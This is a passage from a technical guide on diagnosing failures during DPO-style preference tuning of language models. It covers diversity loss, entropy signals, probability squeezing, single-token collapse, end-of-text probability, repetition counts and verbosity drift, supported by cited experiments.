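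Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, found the same downward trend in OLMo-2-7B with a different measure of diversity. Their score depends on how surprising the tenth answer to a prompt still is to a base model given the first nine. Random text would look very diverse on surprise alone, so they multiply surprise by a coherence term, which is low when the base model assigns the individual answers low probability. On one set of prompts, the score fell from 0.481 for OLMo's base model to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning.

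Counting distinct words and phrases lacks that protection. In the Command R runs, these counts kept rising after entropy had started to fall and quality was declining. On a story-writing task, the Olmo 3 Think model's score for word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over all of post-training, while its score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Even a loss of diversity in meaning isn't necessarily harmful. A judge preferred those narrower stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Some of the lost diversity was also mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. These measurements compare finished training stages, so they don't show when during a DPO run the diversity disappeared.

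### Both directions in online training

Online reinforcement learning is only a comparison here, but it provides clear examples of failures with falling and rising entropy.

Falls in entropy are better known than rises. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped trying new approaches. Training reinforced the actions that had worked, which made the agent less likely to sample others.

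Li and colleagues found rising entropy in agents trained to do household tasks in a text world and to shop on a simulated website. Entropy first fell as the agents learned the required format, then repeatedly surged and subsided. During the surges, the agents repeated more sentences and chose more product attributes that weren't on the page. Li and colleagues attribute the surges to successful and failed attempts having similar internal representations, so making failed attempts less likely also made valid ones less likely. Gradient entanglement in DPO similarly couples the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses.

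Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, also saw entropy rise in over-optimized runs and fall in stable ones. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, with a reward for high entropy. Reversing that reward prevented over-optimization in the 1B model but not in the 2.8B model, so rising entropy may have contributed to the failure without being its only cause. They ran each setting once. *DCPO* (2025) suggests that too little entropy ends exploration and too much makes training unstable.

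Entropy can also fall steeply in a successful run. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Entropy dropped sharply under online DPO but not visibly under offline DPO. The online model still solved more problems on the Math500 test, 58.7% compared with 53.7% for the offline model and 47.4% before training.

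Lanchantin and colleagues caution that offline DPO may have lowered entropy too. Their measurement could have missed the drop because they took it on the training responses, which in the offline run came from an earlier model. TRL's logged entropy has the same limitation.

### What to read beside entropy

Some online methods already require a second sign before they treat falling entropy as a failure. *Long-MDR* (2026) calls it collapse only when entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped improving, then returns to an earlier checkpoint. An offline run has no such reward, but the chosen log-probability and top-10 mass can take over part of its role:

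| Top-10 entropy | Chosen log-probability | Top-10 mass | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Falling | Steady | Probability is moving to other plausible tokens, and quality may still be improving |
| Falling | Falling | Steady | Other tokens have overtaken those in the chosen responses |
| Rising | Falling | Falling | The distribution is flattening and text may become random |
| Falling | Rising | Steady | The policy is sharpening towards the chosen responses |

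The first two rows match the DPO and IPO runs on Command R, and the third matches the hinge runs. The last row follows from the arithmetic and could describe either learning or memorization. In the second row, reading samples is the only way to tell whether the newly favoured outputs are better. Concentration on a single token is a more specific danger.

Mean entropy can hide trouble in a few responses. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) linked collapse in online training without correct answers to learn from to sudden growth in the range of entropies across responses. Logging the 10th and 90th percentiles of entropy beside the mean would reveal a similar spread in an offline run.

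Measuring entropy on newly sampled answers captures what the standard log misses. The 256 answers sampled for a KL estimate can be reused for this. Comparing the answers' meanings would require several answers per prompt, such as 16 answers to each of 16 prompts, which keeps the total at 256.

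## What comes before repetition and collapse?

Repetition begins in the next-token probabilities, so a forward pass over stored text can reveal it before any sampled answer loops. The most detailed evidence is for a shift in the final hidden states that makes the same token more likely at every position. This shift can be visible hundreds of steps before that token dominates the output, but the runs where this happened used losses that push harder than standard DPO. For DPO itself, the most likely early signs are a rising probability on the policy's top-ranked tokens and a falling probability of ending the answer. The evidence for these two signs does not show how far ahead of repetition they appear.

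### How the squeezing effect works

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which yields probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out what happens when training pushes down a single token. In the simplest case, where only the output layer changes, one step changes the logits as follows:

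rejected token r: −s · (1 − p_r)

every other token i: +s · p_i

Here p is a token's current probability and s is the step size (the learning rate times the squared length of the hidden state). The logit of every token except the rejected one rises in proportion to that token's current probability. Dividing by the new total then lowers the probabilities of the tokens whose logits rose least. The rejected token always loses probability, and the most likely of the other tokens always gains some.

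Two made-up examples with s = 1 show how much depends on the rejected token's starting probability:

| Token | Unlikely rejected token: before | After | Likely rejected token: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.69 | 0.793 | 0.49 | 0.675 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.141 | 0.14 | 0.136 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.064 | 0.07 | 0.063 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.126 |

When the rejected token is likely, it supplies almost all of the probability that the most likely token gains. When it is unlikely, it supplies only 0.008 of a 0.103 gain, and the rest comes from reasonable alternatives that there was no reason to suppress. Rejected responses in offline data are often unlikely because another model or a person wrote them.

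DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen response. Where the two responses still share the same preceding text, this cancels the downward push on the rejected response for every token except the chosen token and the rejected token. Squeezing therefore matters after the responses have diverged. Ren and Sutherland left the interaction of the two pushes in a full model to later work.

### From squeezing to repeated text

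Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in language models by training Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of text, including paraphrases of both responses, answers to other questions and random sentences. Under DPO, almost all of these became less likely.

The missing probability had gone to the tokens the policy ranked first. In one experiment, the log-probability of the top-ranked token at each position of the chosen response, summed over all positions, rose from −113 to −63 nats in eight epochs. A developer can log the same total during an ordinary run, since the forward pass already produces the logits. A rise doesn't show whether the top-ranked tokens are good, so it needs to be read alongside the same other measurements as a fall in entropy.

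Ren and Sutherland offer squeezing as a possible explanation of repetition: once the policy is very sure of its favourites, it more easily samples the same phrases again. A later analysis makes that step more precise. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, studied loops in pruned models, which are models made smaller by removing some of their parameters. Their arithmetic applies to any language model. Suppose the text is already in a loop. Among the tokens that the sampling rule allows, let a be the total probability of those that continue the loop and e the total probability of those that leave it. Then

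chance of staying in the loop for one more token = a / (a + e)

If each token has a 0.95 chance of continuing the loop, the loop lasts another 50 tokens 8% of the time. At 0.99, it lasts that long 61% of the time. A small drop in the probability of leaving the loop can therefore turn a short repetition into a long one, and squeezing takes probability from the tokens that would end it.

Lee and colleagues also found that loops depend on very few positions. They generated 1,000 continuations with an unpruned Llama model, found where each loop began, and replaced its first two tokens with alternatives from the model's top two candidates. The share of looping texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. An average over whole responses, such as mean entropy, can easily hide a change at two positions.

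### Extra fine-tuning on rejected responses

If squeezing is worst when the rejected response is unlikely, making that response likelier before DPO should weaken it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by fine-tuning one model on the chosen responses and another on both responses, for two epochs each. Both then went through identical DPO training, and two judges compared their answers:

| DPO epochs | Wins for the model fine-tuned on both, ChatGPT | Claude 3 |
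|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra fine-tuning made the model slightly worse at first but better after DPO. The log-probability of its favourite tokens dropped at the start of DPO and then rose more slowly than in the ordinary run. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the judges differ by 9 to 14 points once DPO has begun. The extended model also saw twice as many responses during fine-tuning, but extra training alone is unlikely to explain these results, because in a separate comparison, longer fine-tuning on only the chosen responses made the later fall in log-probabilities steeper.

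These first experiments used small models and tracked probabilities more closely than text. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) later extended the analysis to GRPO, an online method, and *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applied it to models that take images as well as text. Zhang and colleagues' method, like Gate-DPO, weakens the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely. On MMBench, a test of image understanding, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.6 with this method and 84.9 with ordinary DPO. But the method drew most of its rejected responses from the current policy, so the comparison is partly between online and offline training. Zhang and colleagues also recommend tracking the log-probabilities of held-out responses to decide when to stop training.

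### Collapse onto a token that nobody favoured

Squeezing raises the probability of tokens that the model already found likely. *ECHO* describes a different failure, in which the policy collapses onto a token whose log-probability under the starting model was typically 17 to 39 nats below that of the most likely token. A 17-nat gap means the token started out about 24 million times less likely than the top one.

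The main experiment trained Llama-2-7B on driving decisions, using 5,383 lists of four responses ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. The loss used no reference model. It scored each response by its average log-probability per token and trained the policy to rank the list correctly. On unseen lists, the trained policy put the best response first 99.5% of the time. But after 504 steps, 96% of its samples were degenerate, and almost all of those repeated the meaningless token "textt".

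The cause was a common-mode offset. This is the policy's final hidden state minus the starting model's, averaged over all positions in about 80 stored rejected responses that are run through both models. Subtracting the offset from the difference at each position leaves the residual. Multiplying the offset by the output layer's matrix gives the number of nats it adds to each token's logit.

In the runs the study measured, this shift was nearly the same across prompts. It was also very similar for chosen and rejected responses (cosine 0.83 to 0.996).

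### Why the loss barely changes

A ranking loss depends on differences between scores, so it doesn't change when the offset moves all the scores together. Suppose a junk token has a probability of e^−20 at every position, and a shift raises its logit by 35 nats at each one. The softmax total grows from 1 to about e^15, so every other token loses 15 nats. The chosen and rejected responses both fall by 15 nats per token, and the gap between them stays the same.

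The measurements come close to this idealized case. In a collapsing run on UltraFeedback, the offset alone lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 14.5 nats per token and that of rejected ones by 15.2. Across four collapsing runs, it lowered both by 15 to 65 nats but moved the margin on an average list by no more than 2.7.

Training creates the offset through gradient entanglement, in which an update that lowers the probability of the rejected responses also shifts the hidden states of the chosen ones. The residual then reverses part of the damage where doing so reduces the loss. On the driving lists, the offset alone would have lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 65 nats per token, but the actual drop was only 21.

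### Four tests of cause and effect

A shift that accompanies collapse need not cause it, so the study intervened on the offset in four ways:

1. Keep only the offset. Added to the starting model's hidden states, it put the future dominant token on top at nearly every position of the rejected responses. The residual alone rarely did.
2. Hide it from the loss. The researchers subtracted the offset before computing the loss on rejected responses, so a larger offset no longer lowered their scores. In the main Llama-2 setting, no token took over. The offset kept most of its length but pointed away from the vocabulary.
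3. Inject it. When they added the trained offset to an untrained copy of the model, the dominant token took over on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same length had no such effect.
4. Remove it. Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed model's logits reduced degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 held-out prompts.

The third and fourth tests also show that no single token causes the collapse. When the researchers removed the dominant token's own component from the injected offset, the model collapsed onto another token. When they lowered only the dominant token's logit in the collapsed model, 22% of samples were still degenerate. Banning a repeated token at generation time therefore treats only a symptom. Removing the offset restored normal text, but the recovered policy had never learned the required answer format.

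### How often it happened

The researchers repeated the training with 17 model lineages of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed within six times the original number of steps. Twelve of these settled on a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of one word, such as "crash". Llama-3.2-3B was the clearest exception. Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B also did not meet the criterion for collapse, but their runs stopped at three times the original number of steps.

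Runs counted as collapsed here vary in how damaged they are. A run counts if one token takes most of the probability lost by the rejected responses' tokens, or if most of its samples degenerate. OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B met the first criterion, although only about a fifth of their samples were visibly degenerate. The result of 14 out of 17 applies to the per-token ranking loss, not to preference tuning in general, and most settings were run with a single random seed.

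Llama-2-7B also collapsed when all its weights were trained, so training small adapters was not the cause. That experiment includes a rare forecast. In two earlier runs, the token took over when the learning rates of all the steps so far added up to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. From this, the researchers predicted that a new run would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250. The rule needs earlier collapsed runs of the same model on the same data, so it can help only with repeated runs.

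### The threshold for one token taking over

A token takes over when the offset adds more to its logit than the starting model's preference against it. *ECHO* expresses this as a dose:

dose = (logit advantage the offset gives the token) / (starting model's preference for its own top token)

The dose is the candidate token's advantage divided by the preference it must overcome, both measured against the starting model's top token at that position. On UltraFeedback, the median preference to overcome was 17.5 nats. At that median, an advantage of 10 nats would give a dose of 0.57 and leave the usual top token in place, but an advantage of 20 nats would give a dose of 1.14 and put the candidate ahead.

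Across 510 snapshots from ten collapsing lineages, no token led at most positions while its median dose was below one. In nine lineages measured every 50 steps, the dose passed one before the token took over, and the takeover then took 100 to 300 steps. But a dose above one doesn't always lead to a takeover. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose for the ordinary word fragment "e" reached 2.75, yet "e" led at only 29% of positions and the text stayed nearly as fluent as before.

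### How hard each loss pushes

Losses differ in how large a margin they keep pushing for. *ECHO* calls this margin, in nats per token, the loss's demand. The gradient of a logistic loss never reaches zero, but by a scaled margin of 5 it has fallen to about 1% of its value at zero. Taking that as the stopping point gives:

- Per-token ranking loss: 5/β = 5/0.12 ≈ 42 nats per token.
- SimPO, whose target margin is 1: (5 + 1)/β = 6/2.5 = 2.4 nats per token.
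- DPO, which sums over the response: 5/(β × length) = 5/(0.1 × 182) ≈ 0.3 nats per token.

Only the first exceeds the 17.5-nat preference that a junk token has to overcome. The table shows the results of training on the same UltraFeedback pairs for three passes ("usual") or nine ("triple"). The win rate compares each policy with its own starting model, as judged by a public reward model.

| Loss and starting model | Training | Dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
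|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token, Llama-2-7B | usual | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token with a reference model, Llama-2-7B | triple | 4.53 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO, all weights, Llama-2-7B | usual | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all weights, Llama-2-7B | triple | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | usual | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | triple | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | usual | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
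| DPO, Llama-2-7B | triple | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Textbook DPO did not collapse, even with three times the usual training. It also developed an offset, but the offset was small and did not point toward any particular token. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss made no difference, so the reference model was not what protected DPO. *ECHO* attributes the protection to DPO's low demand.

Demand ranks these losses in the right order, but it doesn't set a safe limit. SimPO's demand of 2.4 nats is far below 17.5, yet SimPO collapsed after triple training when it started from a base model (one without any fine-tuning). It didn't collapse when it started from a fine-tuned model, which is where most developers start.

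DPO's demand also rises when beta is lower or responses are shorter. It goes from 0.3 to 5 nats per token with 10-token responses at a beta of 0.1, and to 2.7 with 182-token responses at a beta of 0.01. In a sweep of beta from 0.1 down to 0.0003, the dose in DPO runs never passed one, although greedy decoding produced repetition on up to 37% of prompts. The reassuring DPO rows in the table are less reliable when responses are very short or beta is very low.

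### Reading the offset during a run

Measuring the offset doesn't require generating text. With a fixed set of 80 stored responses, each measurement needs one forward pass through the policy, and the starting model's hidden states can be computed once and saved. The useful output is a list of the tokens whose logits the offset raises most, with the size of each increase.

In seven of nine lineages, the token that later became dominant was among the top eight on this list up to 1,200 steps before it took over. Held-out ranking accuracy had long since levelled off. A lead of 1,200 steps can come only from an extended run, since the base budget was 504 steps. The researchers read the lists only after the runs had finished.

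During a live run, the size of a token's rise is more informative than its presence on the list of the eight highest tokens, because every run has such a list. At the usual amount of training on UltraFeedback, the runs that collapsed raised the token that would later dominate by more than 20 nats, while DPO and SimPO raised it by less than 3. The overall length of the offset is a poor substitute for this measure. One SimPO run had an offset of length 114 and no dominant token, while a collapsed run had an offset of length 84. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the driving data produced an offset of length 56 that raised no token by more than 3.4 nats.

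For DPO, the evidence supports using this measurement as a low-overhead precaution more than as a proven alarm. The DPO runs on UltraFeedback did not collapse, so they could not show whether the measurement detects collapse, and *ECHO* does not report a false-alarm rate.

### Damage that repetition counts miss

Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, runs with higher held-out ranking accuracy tended to have lower win rates against the starting model. The rank correlation was −0.78 with one reward model as judge and −0.79 with another. DPO runs had accuracies of 63 or 64% and won about two thirds of comparisons, whereas SimPO runs had accuracies of up to 76% and won 10% or fewer. Most of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between loss functions, so it doesn't establish that rising accuracy within one DPO run is a bad sign.

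Many of the losing samples didn't repeat. SimPO's often degenerated into strings of unrelated words, which a repetition count doesn't detect but which have low probability under the starting model. When the researchers tripled SimPO's training from the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the average negative log-probability of its samples under the starting model rose from 1.35 to 3.86 nats per token. The share of repetitive or nearly empty samples went from 1.3% to zero, while the win rate fell from 63% to 34%.

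This measure needs alarms for both high and low values. Unrelated words are hard for the starting model to predict and score high, while repetitive text is easy to predict and scores low. Estimating reverse KL already involves scoring the fresh samples with the starting model, so this measure takes no extra computation.

Repetition counts missed three other patterns in these runs. Sometimes the dominant token took over only after the visible answer had ended. Sometimes the text kept changing on the surface, as in an endless file path, and sometimes it rotated through related words.

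### Why protecting the chosen response isn't enough

Several methods add a penalty to keep the chosen response likely. The simplest penalty is a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. DPO-Positive penalizes the policy only when it gives the chosen response a lower log-probability than the reference model does. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* proposes N-DPO, which keeps the per-token log-probabilities of the responses close to the reference model's.

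*ECHO* compares all three in Llama-2-7B runs with triple training on the driving lists. The last row adds an NLL term, hides the offset from the loss and penalizes its effect on the vocabulary:

| Method | Lost probability captured by one token | Degenerate samples | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL term | 71% | 2% | 97% |
| N-DPO | 78% | 18% | 96% |
| DPO-Positive | 81% | 24% | 96% |
| Offset control | 20% | 6 to 12% | 95% |

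With the NLL term, a developer would see a healthy chosen log-probability, excellent accuracy and almost no repetition, even though one rare token had gained 71% of the probability that the rejected responses lost. The NLL term acts only at positions inside the chosen response, where the residual can offset the shared shift. It doesn't constrain rejected responses or text after the answer ends, and in some runs the takeover moved to the positions after the answer. Because the NLL term keeps the chosen log-probability looking normal, that metric no longer indicates the underlying shift.

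Users may never see the hidden fault if answers end where they should. On UltraFeedback, the NLL-only run won 64% of comparisons with the starting model, close to DPO's 66 to 68%. The penalty is worth using, but developers who add it need to measure elsewhere, such as on rejected responses or continuations past the end of the answer. Controlling the offset prevented collapse in four base models with up to triple the training, but with six times the training, probability in the OLMo models still shifted in other ways, including toward premature endings.

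### The probability of ending the answer

A model stops when it generates a special end-of-text token, so a fall in that token's probability can lead to repetition even if no single word has become dominant. The token is unusual because it ends both responses in a pair, so DPO raises its probability after the chosen response and lowers it after the rejected one.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes large-scale training in which models could repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly when the DPO loss included end tokens and other formatting tokens. Meta's explanation is that training was raising and lowering the probability of the same tokens at once. Meta excluded these tokens from the loss for both the chosen and rejected responses and added an NLL term with a weight of 0.2. The report gives no repetition rates with and without these changes,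 so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured the end token directly in *TD-DPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for therapy dialogues with autistic children, using 912 preference pairs to discourage it from going along with a child's mistakes. DPO raised the share of answers that avoided this from 58% to 87%. But the rate of repeated four-token sequences rose from 0.98% to 4.13%, and the share of answers with at least 30 tokens rose from 2.2% to 10.4%.

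Lai and colleagues gave each model a prompt and the complete reference answer, then recorded the probability that it would end there. This probability was substantially lower after DPO than before. A low probability at that one point can be misleading, because the model may have a good reason to add another sentence, so they let it continue for 16 more tokens and counted the cases in which the end token's probability never rose above a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5. Such cases were more common after DPO at both thresholds.

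DPO had also changed the probabilities of words that both responses shared, although those words carried no information about which response was preferred. To correct this, TD-DPO changes the token weights in the rejected response, doubling the weight of tokens that differ from the chosen response and halving the weight of those the two share. This returned the end token's probability to near its earlier level and reduced repeated sequences to 0.33%, and 92% of answers were good.

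Which response is weighted matters as much as the weights themselves. Applying the same weights to the chosen response alone produced 5.28% repetition, more than ordinary DPO. Responses in this dataset averaged only 13 to 16 characters, so every shared token had an unusually large influence. The results come from finished models, so they link the end token to repetition without showing which changed first.

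The measurement is still easy to add. It takes one forward pass for each of a few hundred held-out answers, or up to 17 per answer with the continuation. The starting model's probability is the baseline, because what is normal depends on the prompts and on how varied good endings are. A rise in the probability in the middle of answers would suggest the opposite problem, abrupt stopping.

### Counting repetition

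A developer needs a consistent measure of repetition to identify when it first becomes visible. The usual measure is the share of four-token sequences that are repeated, averaged over all answers. The same average can result from slight repetition across all answers or from a few answers that loop to the end.

Lee and colleagues separate these cases with coverage, the share of an answer that one repeated sequence accounts for:

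coverage = (occurrences of the sequence × its length) / length of the answer

An answer's score is the highest coverage of any sequence in it, and the final metric is the percentage of answers that score above a fixed threshold. For example, a 10-token sentence that appears 12 times in a 200-token answer covers 60% of it, so the answer counts toward the metric if the threshold is 50%.

The repetition this count can find depends on the sequence length chosen. In the same answer, a four-token piece of the sentence covers only 24%, so a search restricted to four tokens would not flag it. Even if repeats of the sentence filled the whole answer, each four-token piece would cover only 40%. Running the count at several lengths, such as 4, 10 and 30 tokens, catches both short stutters and repeated paragraphs. Exact matching still misses repetition that cycles through different forms of the same word.

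Decoding settings change the count at least as much. Lee and colleagues' unpruned Llama model looped in 5.9% of texts with sampling and 26.6% with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is therefore a more sensitive test, while ordinary sampling gives a better estimate of what users will see. Safeguards against repetition should be off during measurement. *One Byte, One Token* (2026), which converts a 27-billion-parameter model to read and write bytes, describes switching off its decoding guard for such measurements.

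The same project also tried to remove repetition with DPO, using the model's own clean samples as chosen responses and its most repetitive ones as rejected. After 140 steps on 4,460 pairs, the share of samples that repeated or hit the length limit fell from 11.9% to 7.7%. But average length rose from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens, and accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems dropped from 97.7% to 80.7%. A second run, with only 218 pairs, ended with a preference accuracy of 37.5% and more repetition than before.

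## How does verbosity drift show up?

Verbosity drift makes newly sampled answers longer, sometimes within the first tenth of a training pass, while metrics computed on stored pairs look normal. DPO lengthens answers in most runs that report length, including recent ones. A length count reveals the change early, but distinguishing useful detail from padding takes further measurements, and a judge that favours long answers can hide the difference.

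### Why the loss is sensitive to length

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the same change per token affects the reward of a longer response more. At a beta of 0.1, an average log-ratio of 0.02 nats per token gives a 100-token response an implicit reward of 0.2 and a 400-token response 0.8. If the longer response is the chosen one, the pair has a margin of 0.6. When chosen responses are usually longer, the policy can therefore reduce the loss without learning much about their content.

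Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a formal explanation. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities and find that

size of derivative for chosen / size of derivative for rejected = π(rejected) / π(chosen)

A longer response usually has a much lower probability, so the DPO loss has a far larger derivative with respect to that probability. According to one analysis, DPO therefore mainly raises the probability of the chosen response when it is the longer one. When the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly lowers its probability, which doesn't necessarily make the shorter one more likely.

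This derivation overstates the effect because training changes the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. The gradient of a probability is that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the ratio cancels. Both log-probabilities then have the same weight, β·σ(−margin). The remaining length effect comes from summing over tokens, since a longer response contributes more token gradients.

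### Answers longer than anything in the pairs

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, were the first to study verbosity drift in DPO. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF dialogues and Reddit summaries at betas of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers per setting. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The trained models' answers were about twice as long as both on average, and lower betas gave longer answers.

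In a dialogue run at a beta of 0.1, answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Over the rest of the two epochs, length and KL divergence kept rising but the win rate did not improve.

The implicit reward had little or no relation to length on stored responses, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in reward on the policy's own answers. Park and colleagues interpret this as exploitation of the reward outside the training data. Some correlation is inevitable, however, because log-ratios on the policy's own tokens are positive on average, so longer answers tend to accumulate higher rewards. In the experiments on distance from the reference model, length also explained more of the reward in smaller models.

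### Correcting the loss for length

Park and colleagues' remedy, length-regularized DPO (R-DPO), adds the difference in length to the margin:

loss = −log σ( margin + α · (chosen length − rejected length) )

With α at 0.01, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer adds 1 to the value inside σ. At the start of training, this lowers the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The policy therefore learns less from pairs in which length could explain the preference.

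In the dialogue experiment, the regularized run's win rate improved steadily over two epochs and ended higher than ordinary DPO's, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. At the same beta, differences in win rate across settings were not statistically significant. The advantage was clearer among runs with similar answer lengths, where regularized models at low betas beat ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.5 by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. Those regularized models were also further from the reference model, so length and KL need to be measured separately.

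Liu and colleagues' method, LD-DPO, instead gives less weight to the longer response's extra tokens. It counts log-probabilities in full up to the length of the shorter response and multiplies those of the remaining tokens by α, here a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 for both policy and reference, the 400-token response in the earlier example would get a reward of 0.5 instead of 0.8 when paired with the 100-token one.

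The LD-DPO experiments covered two versions each of Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. On AlpacaEval 2, ordinary DPO lengthened answers by 8 to 41%, while LD-DPO left all six models' answers slightly shorter than before training. LD-DPO's length-controlled win rates were 1.9 to 5.3 points higher than DPO's. Part of that advantage may come from tuning, since the experiments tried ten values of α, the weight given to a longer answer's extra tokens, but the paper lists only one setting for each competing method. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ignoring the extra tokens worked less well than counting them at half weight, which suggests that some of the extra text contained useful information.

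#### What recent runs found

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (*BA-DPO*, 2026) compared several corrections for length bias on MultiPref, a dataset of about 31,000 human judgments. Their method learns a separate parameter for the annotators' preference for long responses, so the policy absorbs less of it. SamPO, an earlier method, uses equal numbers of tokens to compute the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses.

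| Method | Tokens, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tokens, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy gap, Llama | Judge's score, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 289 | 310 | – | 4.85 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 | 0.095 | 6.52 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | 317 | −0.038 | 5.73 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 | 0.061 | 6.70 |
| BA-DPO, one shared parameter | 341 | 344 | 0.034 | 6.10 |

The accuracy gap is reward accuracy on held-out pairs in which one response is at least 1.5 times as long as the other, minus reward accuracy on the remaining pairs. It requires no generated text, so a developer can log it during training. A positive gap suggests the implicit reward relies on length, although pairs with large length differences may also be easier to rank for other reasons. R-DPO's negative gap suggests it overcorrected for length and favours short responses.

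The strength of R-DPO's length penalty is hard to choose. Its optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by an extra factor of exp(−α × length/β). With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, 100 extra tokens make a response about 22,000 times less likely unless a higher reward compensates. Ferrara and colleagues found that a published setting of 0.02 cut answers to 138 tokens on their data. It also raised the share of answers with Markdown formatting to 70%, above DPO's level.

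Making answers shorter can introduce a new fault. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using online reinforcement learning with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, but it expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its multiple-choice scores held steady. None of the 30 published bias corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out replacing one bias with another. They recommend measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness together on the policy's own answers.

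### Detail, padding, failure to stop and repetition

Mean answer length can rise because a few answers become very long or because all answers become somewhat longer. The median can distinguish these cases even when the mean is the same. Suppose every answer starts at 200 tokens. If 5% of answers then run to a limit of 2,048 and the rest stay the same, the mean rises to 292 tokens but the median stays at 200. If every answer instead becomes 46% longer, the mean and median both rise to 292.

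The table gives the pattern to expect from each cause:

| Cause | Median length | Longest 5% of answers | Share reaching the token limit | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful detail | Rises | Rises | Little change | Win rate rises at matched length |
| Padding | Rises | Rises | Little change | Win rate is flat or falls at matched length |
| Failure to stop | Little change at first | Rises sharply | Rises | Text continues after a complete answer |
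| Repetition | Little change at first | Rises sharply | Often rises | Repeated sequences cover more of the text |

A falling end-of-text probability also helps to identify failure to stop, but padding can grow without it.

Length should also be logged by prompt type. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DPO lengthened Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers on AlpacaEval 2 from 373 to 437 tokens but shortened them on MT-Bench from 359 to 321. Averaging the two sets would have hidden most of the change. Prompt type also matters when judging added length, which the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes as helpful for reasoning but often undesirable in ordinary chat.

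A developer can measure win rate at matched length by comparing only answers of similar length, for example within 10% of each other. This may leave few pairs if the policy has become much more verbose. AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), avoids that problem by matching the length of the reference answers to that of the answers being tested.

### When the judge favours long answers

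A judge that rewards length can make verbosity drift look like improvement. In the MultiPref runs on Llama, runs with longer answers always got higher scores from the judge. BA-DPO may therefore have scored lower than DPO because its answers were shorter, because they were worse, or both.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how much verbosity can change a model's win rate without any training. Against its own standard answers, a GPT-4 model has a win rate of 50% by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

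Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

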